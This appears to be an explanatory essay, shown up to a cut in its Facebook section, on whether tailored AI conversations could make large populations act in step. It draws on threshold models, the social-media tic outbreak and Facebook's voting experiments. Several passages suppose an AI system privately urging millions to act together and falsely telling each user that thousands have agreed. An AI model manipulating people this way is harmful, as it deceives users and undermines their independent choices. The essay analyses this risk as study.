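# Could personalized AI persuasion make large populations act in step?

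## How large numbers of people come to act alike at the same time

Behaviour is synchronized when many people take the same kind of action within a short period, and more of them do so than would if each chose independently. Bank runs, panic buying and sudden street protests are familiar examples. The people involved can usually see or hear what others are doing, whether in a crowd, through rumour or on the news. A conversational AI system, by contrast, can hold millions of separate conversations and tailor what it says to each person, while nobody in one conversation sees the others. Could such conversations lead many people to take the same real-world action at about the same time, and how would anyone notice?

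Seven cases bear on the question: an outbreak of tic-like symptoms among teenagers; Facebook's voting experiment; the rush to buy GameStop shares and the run on Silicon Valley Bank; Nepal's protests of September 2025; experiments in which AI asked people to act; attempts at AI persuasion outside the laboratory; and the behaviour of users of OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o. They appear to have little in common, and comparing them requires some terminology and simple arithmetic.

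### Acting more and acting together

Suppose each of a million people has a 1 percent chance of phoning a legislator's office on a given day, so that 10,000 call on an average day. If a campaign raises everyone's chance to 1.1 percent, the average rises to 11,000, but people still decide independently, so the number of calls varies little from day to day. If their decisions instead become more correlated, the office may still average 10,000 calls a day over a year, but get 7,000 on one day and 14,000 on another. An office with enough staff for 11,000 calls a day could handle the higher average but not a day with 14,000.

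A standard formula shows how much bunching a given correlation produces. Take N people, each with probability p of acting, and let r be the correlation between the choices of any two of them. The number who act then has the variance

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each person contributes p(1 − p), and each person's link with each of the N − 1 others adds r times that amount. Statisticians use the expression for clustered data. Lesnoff and Lancelot give it in the same form in *betabin*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, where they call r the intracluster correlation.

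For N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.01, the part outside the square bracket is 9,900. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day strays from the average. It is about 100 people when r = 0 and about 3,150 when r = 0.001. Nobody could detect a correlation of 0.001 by watching two people, or even a few hundred, because in a group of 300 it increases the standard deviation by only 14 percent. The effect is much larger in a population of a million because the correlation applies to some 500 billion pairs of people.

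Small shared changes in people's chance of acting can produce such a correlation, even if no one influences anyone else. If everyone's chance rises and falls together, typically by 0.3 percentage points around the 1 percent average, r is already close to 0.001. A larger population does not remove this variation. Independent luck averages out as numbers grow, but with r fixed at 0.001, the share who act keeps varying by about 0.3 percentage points however many people there are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same result for AI agents in simulated financial markets, where the correlated part of the risk persists as the number of agents grows.

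The value of r does not show why people move together. It can be the same whether they are all responding to a news bulletin or imitating one another, though these two causes probably call for different remedies.

### Three routes, and chance

The simplest route is a common cause, one event or message that reaches many people separately and moves them in the same direction. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people along a street all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, in response to the rain rather than to each other. Real cases seldom involve only a common cause. Even in this example, Granovetter adds, a few people probably look at their neighbours first.

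Contagion means that one person's belief or action makes others who encounter it more likely to adopt it. Applause spreads this way. For *The dynamics of audience applause* (2013), Mann, Faria and colleagues filmed six groups of students at the University of Leeds, 107 people in all, responding to short talks. After the first person clapped, the rate at which the rest joined in rose in proportion to the share of the room already clapping. Sitting next to someone who was clapping made no further difference, presumably because people were responding to the noise. On average, the last person started clapping about three seconds after the first.

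When Mann and colleagues ran their fitted model of applause 10,000 times with identical settings, most rounds came to between 9 and 15 claps per person, but some passed 30. The simulated audiences all liked the talk equally well, and the totals differed only because of chance in when each person stopped. So the size of a contagious response is a poor guide to the strength of feeling behind it. The real applause followed an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. The same curve would appear if everyone reacted to the first clap after a short personal delay, which is much closer to a common cause, so the curve alone doesn't establish contagion, though people often take it as the signature of it. Mann and colleagues needed the exact timing of each person's claps to tell the two explanations apart.

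The remaining route is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) give driving as an everyday example in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. Drivers need to know that people keep to the right and that other drivers know it too. The same holds for any action that benefits people only if others take it too. In the stag hunt game, two hunters who cannot talk to each other must each choose between catching small game alone and hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both take part. In earlier experiments that De Freitas and colleagues summarize, people were more likely to go for the stag when a public smoke signal announced it than when they learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

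They ran their own experiments on how people recognize common knowledge, since no one can think through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows". In one of them, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who both see a student spill coffee in a library. When the guards stood in full view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants accepted that each had grounds for a belief about the other's knowledge nested eighteen layers deep. When each guard saw the spill from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 17.5 percent did. People evidently take a public event as grounds to assume that everybody knows that everybody knows. The study was small and measured what people infer rather than what they do.

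With common knowledge, unlike contagion, nobody has to go first. If everyone expects everyone else to arrive at noon, they can all arrive at noon. But common knowledge only makes coordination possible, and people may still not coordinate. Before Mexico's 2015 municipal elections, researchers gave voters leaflets about mayors' misuse of funds, and in some places loudspeakers announced that the leaflets were coming. According to *When Does Information Influence Voters*, the loudspeakers created common knowledge but did not meaningfully help voters coordinate.

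An analyst should rule out coincidence before considering any of these explanations. In the example of a million people, independent choices keep the daily count within about 200 of the average on 95 days out of 100. A day with 13,000 calls would be thirty standard deviations above the average, which is too far to be chance. But an analyst who tracks a thousand unrelated kinds of behaviour should expect about one of them each day to be at least three standard deviations above its average by chance alone. Chance also causes proportionally larger swings in small groups. In a town of 1,000, where the average is ten calls, a day with sixteen is little evidence of a common cause.

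### Thresholds and tipping points

In the Leeds lecture rooms, each additional person clapping made others more likely to join by about the same amount. Risky actions can spread more abruptly because they become safer as more people take part. The more people riot, the less likely the police are to arrest any one of them. Granovetter built his model around this fact. A person's threshold is the number of other people they must see acting before they join in. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts unprompted, and someone with a threshold of 80 waits for 80 others. The threshold reflects everything that affects the decision, from conviction to fear of losing a job, so two people with the same threshold may have different politics.

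Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person at 1, only the instigator riots, because everyone else needs at least two rioters. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the crowds differ only by one point in one person's threshold.

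The example can be taken a step further than he took it. If the gap stays in place and every threshold drops by one, with zero as the floor, the two people who needed two companions now need only one. They join the instigator, which makes three, and the rest follow one by one. Making everyone very slightly more willing has raised participation from 1 to 100.

Let F(s) be the share of the population whose thresholds are at or below s. If a share s is acting now, a share F(s) will be acting at the next step, and the process stops where F(s) = s. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for a complete cascade in headcounts. For every L from zero to one less than the group's size, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. A cascade stalls at the lowest L where this condition fails.

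The example of 100 people with evenly spaced thresholds is a special case. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) models the share of people with thresholds up to x as x raised to a power α. Even spacing corresponds to α = 1, the exact boundary between two outcomes. In a very large population, one instigator sets off nearly everyone when α is below 1 and hardly anyone when it is above 1. Fontanari also finds that this sudden jump doesn't happen in every population. Where there is a substantial group of very reluctant people, participation rises smoothly from zero as the rest become more willing.

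Single gaps also matter less in large populations because people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In Granovetter's model they do, but real people sometimes act on a whim or hesitate when their threshold is met. Macy and Evtushenko added this kind of noise, with an average error rate of about 3 percent, to groups of 100 near a tipping point. Without noise, a quarter of the groups reached almost full participation and the rest failed, depending on who happened to be in them. With noise, all of them reached it. Groups of 1,000 got there faster, while groups of 10 stayed unpredictable. In a city of a million, someone will always act on a whim and fill the gap left by a missing person with a threshold of 1.

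What survives is the sensitivity to the distribution as a whole. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25 percent. As he widened the curve, the number of rioters per hundred crept up to about six, and then, at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, leapt to nearly 100. Solving his equation for a very large population on either side of a small uniform push gives the following shares of people who end up acting:

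| Spread of thresholds (standard deviation) | Average threshold 25% | Average threshold 24% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 12 points | 4% | nearly everyone |

In both rows, the push lowers everyone's threshold by one percentage point. It moves three people in a thousand when the population is far from the tipping point, and almost the whole population when it is close. This is the best theoretical reason to take small persuasive effects seriously. It also means that a small average effect measured in one population is weak evidence of what the same push would do in another that is closer to its tipping point.

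Granovetter concedes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, so nobody can easily tell where the tipping point is. In the one test he reports, a dissertation on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages, David Dozier estimated women's thresholds from their backgrounds and used them to forecast adoption. His forecasts were worse than those from ordinary methods when background explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when it explained more. Even the better forecasts are uncertain evidence, because some of the background data may have reflected the outcome.

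A firmer limit on the model is that people must see others acting. Granovetter discusses a village where women would adopt family planning if enough neighbours did, but the neighbours who have adopted it keep quiet, so many women don't act because they don't know their thresholds have been met. His basic version also assumes that everyone can watch everyone else. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) argues that, with commonly assumed threshold distributions, the basic version usually ends with either no one or everyone acting, which is unrealistic. In the paper's own version, people respond to their neighbours in a network, and a cascade can stop partway.

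### What tailored AI conversations change

An AI system could ask a retired teacher and a young electrician to phone the same senator on the same Tuesday, talking to the teacher about pensions and to the electrician about the price of tools. The two transcripts would share few sentences but contain the same request. When people receive the same request through leaflets or broadcasts, it is usually in the same words.

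The evidence is mixed on whether tailoring makes the request more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalization as conflicting, and cites large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 that attributed the AI's persuasiveness to the factual richness of its answers instead. Either way, a modest effect on each person is enough to raise r if people receive the same request at the same time.

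All the conversations share one operator or one model. An operator might instruct the system to promote some action, or the model might lean the same way with everybody as a by-product of its training. Either would be a common cause, like the rain in Weber's example. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility in milder matters. It cites studies in which help from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made different people's writing and ideas more alike. Copies of one model also tend to choose alike. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), they settled on the same action far more reliably than humans did, and were far worse than humans when the task was to choose differently. Using rival products may not restore much variety, since in the simulated markets of *Why Better Models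 Can Create Riskier Systems* two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker ones from the same company. These last two results concern what models choose for themselves, though. People who consult them may not act alike, because people ignore a good deal of advice.

Each conversation is also private, and in this respect AI persuasion is weaker than a broadcast. A teacher who gets a request doesn't know that an electrician got the same one. Private messages don't create common knowledge by themselves, however many are sent, so they don't assure people that others will join them. People may need that assurance before they do something that involves risk or sacrifice. A million people could each be willing to march if the others did, and all stay home because none of them knows the others are willing.

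That privacy can break down in several ways. People talk to each other. Williamson's *How non-partisan social media ad campaigns can improve electoral accountability* summarizes a Latin American field experiment in which political information sent through online ads also persuaded voters who had only heard about it from others, especially when the campaign reached a large part of the electorate. The system might also tell each user that thousands of others have agreed to take part. In Granovetter's model, if everyone overestimates participation by the same amount, the effect is the same as lowering every threshold by that amount, so a false report would work as well as a true one for as long as people believed it. Even without being told, some people may assume that others will join them, like the 17.5 percent in the library experiment who took a private observation to be shared knowledge.

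In the simplest case, other people may be able to see the action even though the conversations that prompted it were private. The people persuaded in those conversations act first, and others can then copy them. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) studies this kind of start, with a fixed share of the population already active instead of Granovetter's single instigator, and finds that participation can still jump abruptly at a critical point. People who never spoke to any AI system may join a queue outside a bank or a crowd in a square because they see others there. If an action leaves nothing for others to see and nobody mentions it, it spreads no further than the people whom the conversations persuaded directly.

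## The outbreak of tic-like symptoms among teenagers, 2020–2022

Mass psychogenic illness is the spread of real symptoms through a group with no infection or toxin to explain them. In its classic form it spreads among people who see and hear each other every day. In January 1962 three girls at a mission boarding school in Kashasha, in what is now Tanzania, began having fits of laughing and crying. The fits lasted from a few hours to 16 days and affected 95 of the 159 pupils but none of the teachers. The school closed in March. Laughing attacks then affected 217 people in April and May in Nshamba, a village where several of the girls lived. The epidemic reached other schools and took about 18 months to die out, but it stayed within 100 miles of the town of Bukoba.

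An outbreak in Le Roy, New York, in 2011–12 also centred on a school. About twenty people, nearly all of them teenage girls, developed twitches, verbal outbursts and seizure-like episodes. State investigators looked for mould, chemicals and other environmental causes and found none. Neurologists diagnosed conversion disorder, in which distress takes the form of physical symptoms. Some of the girls posted about their illness online and appeared on national television. The outbreak was the first of its kind in which reports of the illness spread through social networks. Many of the girls improved once the attention died down.

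In 2012 the sociologist Robert Bartholomew and two colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such an illness could spread through social media alone, among people with no other connection. The Le Roy outbreak left this unclear because all but one of the patients attended the same school.

### Sudden tics in several countries

Clinics for tic disorders saw the first cases of a new kind in 2019 and many more from mid-2020. Pringsheim, Ganos and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Onset Functional Tic‐Like Behaviors in Young Females During the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, described strikingly similar patients at eight clinics in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The patients were 12 to 25 years old, and almost all were girls or young women.

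Their symptoms looked like Tourette syndrome, the best-known tic disorder, but differed from it. Tourette usually starts between the ages of four and seven with small tics such as blinking, sniffing or throat clearing. The tics come and go, and more elaborate ones may appear over months or years. It affects more than three boys for every girl. The new patients went from few or no symptoms to their worst within hours or days. They flung their arms about, hit themselves or their parents, and shouted odd phrases or obscenities, while simple tics like blinking were rare. Drugs that suppress tics seldom helped. Doctors call such symptoms functional, meaning that the nervous system works abnormally but they can find no damage or disease to explain it.

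*The spectrum of functional tic-like behaviours* (2023) pools the largest collection of cases. Ten specialist clinics in eight countries reviewed their records from late 2019 to June 2022 and found 294 patients, 87 percent of them female. Symptoms peaked within a month in 70 percent of patients, and almost 60 percent said they had seen tic-related content on social media. The registry describes well what the patients had in common, but it has no comparison group and leaves out people who never saw a specialist.

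General practitioners' records are a better guide to the scale of the outbreak. Jack, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of tics in children*, searched the English records of 3.9 million people aged 4 to 18 for each person's first tic. Among girls aged 12 to 18, the rate was 2.5 per 10,000 a year in 2015–2019, 10.3 in 2020 and 13.1 in 2021. Among boys of the same age, it rose from 4.6 to 4.7 and then 6.2. At the 2015–2019 rate, about 240 of the teenage girls would have had a first tic recorded in 2020 and 2021, but 1,117 did. The excess was slightly under two in every thousand girls in this age group, which the outbreak hit hardest. The true share was probably higher, because some people with symptoms never see a doctor.

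A household survey in Germany found a similar order of magnitude. Between 0.17 and 0.36 percent of its 9,253 respondents described such symptoms in connection with social media, according to *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026). The estimate is rough because it rests on some 16 to 33 people, none of whom had ever received a formal diagnosis.

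### The same phrases from strangers

In Calgary, Pringsheim and colleagues compared 20 of the new patients with 270 who had ordinary tic disorders. Eighteen of the 20 repeated random words or phrases, such as "beans", "knock knock" and "woo hoo". All 20 had watched influencers with tics or Tourette syndrome, mainly on TikTok, and the clinicians noticed that the patients' behaviour resembled what the videos showed.

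The German cases are easier to trace because they lead to one YouTube channel, Jan Zimmermann's *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the brain"). It started in February 2019 and had a million subscribers in less than three months. The first patient came to the clinic in Hannover that May. In 2021 Müller-Vahl, Pisarenko and colleagues, in *Stop that! It's not Tourette's*, called the cases the first outbreak of a new type of mass sociogenic illness (another name for mass psychogenic illness) that spreads solely through social media. The patients had no personal contact with Zimmermann or with one another. They shouted "Pommes" (French fries), "Bombe" (bomb) and "Fliegende Haie" (flying sharks), often in an unnaturally low voice, threw pens at school and crushed eggs in the kitchen. Zimmermann does the same in his videos. He has Tourette syndrome, but Müller-Vahl and colleagues judged from the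 videos that many of the symptoms he shows are functional too.

For *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (2022), Fremer, Szejko and colleagues then interviewed and examined 32 of the 44 such patients the clinic had seen by September 2021. All 32 had elaborate movements and outbursts that overlapped with Zimmermann's. Seventeen had given their condition an old-fashioned German name, such as Günter or Hildegard, as he calls his own "Gisela".

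Some of this overlap is weak evidence. The patients' most common outbursts were ordinary German insults, which any angry teenager might shout, and the channel has 336 videos, so it is easy to find a match for most symptoms. The flying sharks and the names are much harder to explain without the videos. Müller-Vahl and colleagues also blame climate anxiety and a culture that prizes uniqueness, but they rely on general commentary about young people rather than measurements of their patients.

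### How watching might lead to tics

Pringsheim et al. and Fremer et al. propose nearly the same sequence of events, beginning with a vulnerable person, though nobody has tested the whole sequence. Two-thirds of the patients in the international registry had an anxiety disorder. In Hannover, 26 of the 32 patients had trouble with social behaviour, such as fitting into groups or making friends, and 15 had been bullied.

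Stress comes next, from a family conflict, exams or a lockdown. Andersen, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying the Differences between Patients with Organic Tics and Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, compared 53 Danish patients with functional tics and 200 with ordinary ones. They found a psychosocial trigger around the time of onset in 79 percent of the functional cases and 13.5 percent of the others. The real gap is probably smaller, because families can more easily connect an event with symptoms that began suddenly last month than with tics that developed gradually from the age of six.

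The video then gives the distress a form. The Hannover patients told their doctors that they admired Zimmermann for his openness and for succeeding despite his condition. Pringsheim and colleagues suggest that popular videos of this kind may lead viewers to believe that tics bring acceptance. A viewer who has had one tic-like movement pays close attention to the next, which makes further ones more likely. Consistent with this account, 31 of the 32 Hannover patients had fewer symptoms when distracted.

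Other people's reactions may keep the symptoms going. In Hannover, 19 patients had gained privileges, such as permission to walk out of class or fewer household chores, and 18 received more affection or attention. Eleven had shown their symptoms on social media, where they could become models for others. But families and schools make allowances for many kinds of illness, so the privileges may be only a result of the symptoms. Gary and colleagues summarize a later follow-up of 30 Hannover patients, in which those who had stopped receiving such benefits did better. This could also be because recovery itself would end most of the privileges. Changes in social media use were not associated with recovery, so if the videos mattered, they probably mattered most at the start.

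### Stress, referrals and memory

The pandemic might explain the outbreak even without tic videos. In England the rate among teenage girls was 2.0 per 10,000 a year in May 2020, 11.5 in July and around 20 from September to December. It peaked at 24.7 in March 2021, towards the end of the third national lockdown. Other functional illnesses also increased. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Cavanna, Spini and colleagues, 2024) cites American specialists who diagnosed 60 percent more new patients with functional movement disorders in the first eight months of the pandemic. Only 4 of the 45 patients they diagnosed in that period had tic-like symptoms, so stress was evidently also causing illnesses unrelated to tic videos.

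But the outbreak in Germany began too early for this explanation. The first patient reached the Hannover clinic eight months before the country's first COVID-19 case, and 19 of the 32 patients whom Fremer and colleagues studied had symptoms before the virus arrived. Lockdown also cannot explain why patients who did not know each other shouted about flying sharks. Stress seems to explain much of the number and timing of cases, and the videos seem to explain the form the illness took.

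Müller-Vahl and colleagues cite the sex ratio of their patients as further evidence that videos played a role. Half of their patients were male, while in Canada girls and women outnumbered boys and men by about nine to one. The most influential performer in Germany was a man, Zimmermann, while in the English-speaking countries it was a young woman on TikTok. Germany and Canada went through the same pandemic, so the comparison suggests that the videos influenced who became ill. However, the Hannover series includes only people who had seen the tic videos. If Zimmermann's channel had a large male audience, such a sample would contain many male patients whether or not the channel made anyone ill.

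Changes in referral and diagnosis could also create an apparent outbreak. *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic‐like Behaviors* (Müller‐Vahl and Edwards, 2021) reports that specialists at first suspected attacks of ordinary tics or a rare form of Tourette syndrome. The Calgary registry had no category for functional tics until 2020, so a comparison with its earlier years is of little use. Elsewhere the evidence for a real increase is strong. At the five clinics for which Pringsheim and colleagues give figures, total referrals rose at three, held steady at one and fell at one, yet the share of functional cases rose sharply at all five. A Boston clinic in the review by Gary and colleagues went from 2 new functional cases before the pandemic to 17 after it began, while ordinary tic cases barely changed, from 114 to 112. The English figures count tics of every kind, so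 a change of label cannot have raised them. They also rose in 2020, before clinicians began to publish their case series, so publicity about those reports can't have caused the early increase.

The role of the videos is harder to establish, because nearly all the evidence for it depends on what patients remembered afterwards. Clinicians asked about viewing once the symptoms had begun, and many of them already suspected TikTok. Some patients may also have looked up tic videos because they had tics. Gary and colleagues, together with the registry, give these figures:

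| Patients | Number | Reported seeing tic content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calgary, to June 2021 | 20 | 100% |
| Danish national clinic, May 2020 to June 2021 | 28 | 96% |
| Same Danish clinic, May 2020 to April 2022 | 53 | 57% |
| Birmingham, England, April 2020 to March 2023 | 105 | 50% |
| Minnesota high school, autumn 2021 | 8 | 38% |
| International registry, late 2019 to June 2022 | 294 | almost 60% |

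The two Danish series share 23 patients. If both coded exposure in the same way, only seven or eight of the thirty patients who appear only in the later series reported any. Perhaps clinicians asked about it less insistently over time, or perhaps the later patients had picked up the symptoms from other people. In a Minnesota school cluster, all eight girls had seen tics in person, and health investigators concluded that contact between them was the likely driver. The larger outbreak therefore included one of the classic kind, spread through personal contact, so "solely through social media" is too strong a description of the whole.

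A controlled study from Calgary, also in the review by Gary and colleagues, compared patients who had functional tics with Tourette patients and with people who had neither condition. It found no significant difference in their exposure to tic content, which weakens the video explanation but doesn't refute it. If nearly every teenager had seen such videos, exposure would be similar in those who fell ill and those who didn't, even if none of them would have fallen ill without the videos. To test this, researchers would need a sizeable group who had never seen any, and by 2021 such teenagers may have been hard to find.

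### How the outbreak faded

In England the rate among teenage girls fell after March 2021, though in December it was still above its pre-pandemic level. Most patients improved too. At Boston Children's Hospital, about three-quarters of 56 adolescents were better after an average of 17 months, whichever treatment they had received. Of the 30 patients in the Hannover follow-up, 7 had recovered completely after about two years and another 16 were much better. Other clinics had more mixed results. The 83 patients in a Calgary study improved on average over a year, but 19 to 25 percent got worse in each six-month period. In London about 65 percent of 43 patients had improved or recovered, but by then three-quarters had other functional symptoms.

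It isn't clear what ended the outbreak. Schools had reopened, lockdowns had eased, and doctors had learned to tell patients that they did not have Tourette syndrome. Four of the Hannover patients improved markedly as soon as they heard this, and the symptoms in Le Roy had also declined quickly after the diagnosis. The least likely explanation is that the videos disappeared, at least in Germany, where Zimmermann's channel still had 2.2 million subscribers in January 2022. Even at the height of the outbreak, very few of the people who watched the videos fell ill.

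### What carries over to conversations with AI

The German cases suggest that people can come to behave alike without being in the same place. The patients watched videos in separate homes and did not need to see one another fall ill. No one had asked them to do anything. In this respect they resemble the users of an AI system that shows the same bias in every conversation, a bias that no operator intended.

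But all those viewers saw the same man do the same things. An AI system could repeat an idea or a phrase to millions of people in separate conversations, but the wording would vary and there would be no shared performance to copy, so people would probably have much less to imitate. In the proposed mechanism, attention from parents, schools and online followers kept symptoms going. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer, so it could provide that attention at any hour. Reports of delusions among chatbot users are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

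The symptoms were also involuntary, although many of the Hannover patients could suppress them, typically for about 15 minutes. If an AI system asks someone to sign a petition or withdraw savings, that person can think it over and refuse. The spread of tics is therefore weak evidence of how many people would agree to such a request.

The outbreak was also small and spread out over time. At Kashasha, 60 percent of the pupils had laughing attacks within a few weeks. In England, the extra recorded tic cases amounted to less than 0.2 percent of teenage girls over two years. The same proportion of a million people would be about 1,800, or two or three new cases a day. That many extra calls would go unnoticed among the 10,000 daily calls to a legislator's office. Specialist clinics noticed the outbreak because they had seen so few such patients before and because the symptoms were so odd.

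## Facebook's voting experiment and the evidence for contagion through networks

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook assigned messages at random to about 61 million adults, and researchers then checked official records to see who had voted. Few other studies have measured how a single online message changes what a large population does, or what the recipients' friends do.

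### The 2010 election

Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, divided the American adults who opened Facebook on election day into three groups. About 60 million saw a "social message" above their News Feed, the page that shows friends' posts. The message urged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places and offered a button marked "I Voted". It also showed a running count of users who had pressed the button and up to six profile pictures of friends who had pressed it. Another 611,000 people saw the same message without the pictures. A control group of 613,000 saw no message.

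People may press a button without having voted, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voter records. *Yahtzee* describes the procedure, which matched people in groups and kept individual users anonymous. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the social message than in the control group. Turnout among those who saw the message without pictures was the same as in the control group.

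The plain message's estimated effect of zero has a standard error of 0.28 points, so the message may have had some effect. But the version with pictures of friends beat the plain one by 0.39 points, which suggests that the friends' faces mattered most. Both versions included the running count, so even the plain message told people that a great many strangers had voted, and it had no measurable effect. An AI system that told users how many strangers had agreed to take part might therefore achieve less than Granovetter's threshold model implies. But the total may matter more for risky actions, since voting is safe however few others do it.

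Because the social message was assigned at random, Bond and colleagues could also measure contagion. They compared turnout among friends of people who received the message with turnout among friends of people in the control group, and similarity between friends could not explain a difference. They found no effect on voting among ordinary Facebook friends, but they did find one among close friends, whom they identified by how often two people interacted on the site. An average user had about ten close friends, and each one who received the message raised the user's own chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. That estimate is slightly outside the range of −0.181 to 0.174 that contained 95 percent of the estimates when the researchers reshuffled the assignments at random in simulations.

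Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains the direct figure. The researchers multiplied the 6.3 million matched users, nearly all of whom saw the social message, by the 0.39 percent effect to get about 25,000 votes. Because the voter records covered some 40 percent of registered voters, they then divided by 0.4 to get roughly 60,000. This is well below 0.39 percent of 60 million, or 234,000, because the method cautiously assumes no effect on users whom the researchers could not match. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 9,000 to 110,000.

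The 340,000 votes amounted to 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. An effect this small matters only because the message reached so many people on the same day. Smaller studies would usually miss such an effect. If half the population votes anyway, a study needs about 250,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 points.

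### The 2012 replication

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already urging nearly everyone to vote. This time they separated two treatments, a banner like the 2010 social message and News Feed stories saying that particular friends had voted. To give most users the same experience, they assigned 96 percent to both treatments and only 1 percent to neither.

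Turnout was 74.08 percent with both treatments and 73.91 percent with neither. This gap of 0.17 points could easily be due to chance. When Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. Such an adjustment is a standard way to make a randomized comparison more precise, but a result that depends on it is less secure.

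| | 2010 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users matched to voter records | 6.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Direct effect on turnout (percentage points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect per close friend who got the message (percentage points) | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Average number of close friends | about 10 | about 5 |
| Votes gained directly | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Votes gained through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

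The 2010 and 2012 direct effects are closer than they look, because the 2012 figure covers all matched users, including those who never opened Facebook that day. Rescaled to those who did, it is about 0.35 points. The replication therefore supports a direct effect of a few tenths of a point. It also supports contagion between close friends, with stronger statistical evidence than in 2010, since 99 percent of the reshuffled estimates fell between −0.09 and 0.07.

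The size of that contagion is less certain. The effect per friend was less than half as large in 2012 as in 2010, even though the 2012 definition of a close friend was stricter and should have picked out more influential people. Only the banner's effect spread to friends. The News Feed stories had almost no effect on the close friends of people who received them, perhaps because they had to compete with everything else in the feed. Jones and colleagues did not test a banner without friends' names, so the evidence for the finding about the pictures still comes only from the 2010 experiment.

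### Why similar behaviour among friends proves little

Without random assignment, contagion is much harder to establish. The best-known attempt is *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007), which followed 12,067 people connected to a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts. A person's chance of becoming obese was 57 percent higher (confidence interval 6 to 123 percent) if someone they had named as a friend became obese in the same period. If the two had named each other, it was 171 percent higher. The study found no such effect between immediate neighbours.

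Friends might gain weight together without influencing each other. People tend to befriend those who resemble them (homophily), and friends often share surroundings, so a new fast-food restaurant could affect them both. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both gain weight because of their injuries. In a table of friendships and weights, it would look as though one had influenced the other.

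Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that this problem is general. They give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who might jump off a bridge. Suppose they became friends because both love thrills, a trait that no researcher has recorded. If Joey jumps on Monday, that is evidence that he loves thrills, and therefore that his friend Ian does too and will jump on Tuesday. Joey's jump predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it. Controlling for Ian's own past jumps does not remove the connection, and neither does collecting more data of the same kind. To tell whether Joey influenced Ian, a researcher has to record the traits that lead to the friendship or those that lead to the behaviour, or else make strong assumptions about how those traits work.

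Christakis and Fowler had tried to get round the problem by looking at who named whom as a friend. If a shared event made both friends gain weight, the direction of the friendship should not matter. But a person's risk of obesity rose when someone they had named became obese, and showed no clear change when the friend who became obese had named them but they had not named that friend. Shalizi and Thomas found the same kind of asymmetry in a simulated network where people did not influence each other. It can arise if the people whom others name as friends differ systematically in the hidden trait and the trait's effect on behaviour varies with its level. Obesity may still be contagious, but the Framingham data cannot show whether it is.

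The resulting error can be large. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) used an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some posts containing links shared by friends to measure how much seeing a friend share a link makes someone share it too. They then estimated the same effect from ordinary user data. A simple comparison overstated it by 320 percent. Adjusting for demographics hardly helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91 percent of the error, and adding thousands of other measures of past behaviour removed over 97 percent. Eckles and Bakshy caution that such adjustments may not work for rare or new behaviour. An analyst investigating a sudden wave of calls to legislators might face that difficulty, because most callers would have no history of calling.

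### Moods in the News Feed

Facebook also tested whether emotions spread. For *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), the company altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. For one group, it left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, some that contained negative words. For control groups, it left out a similar number of posts at random.

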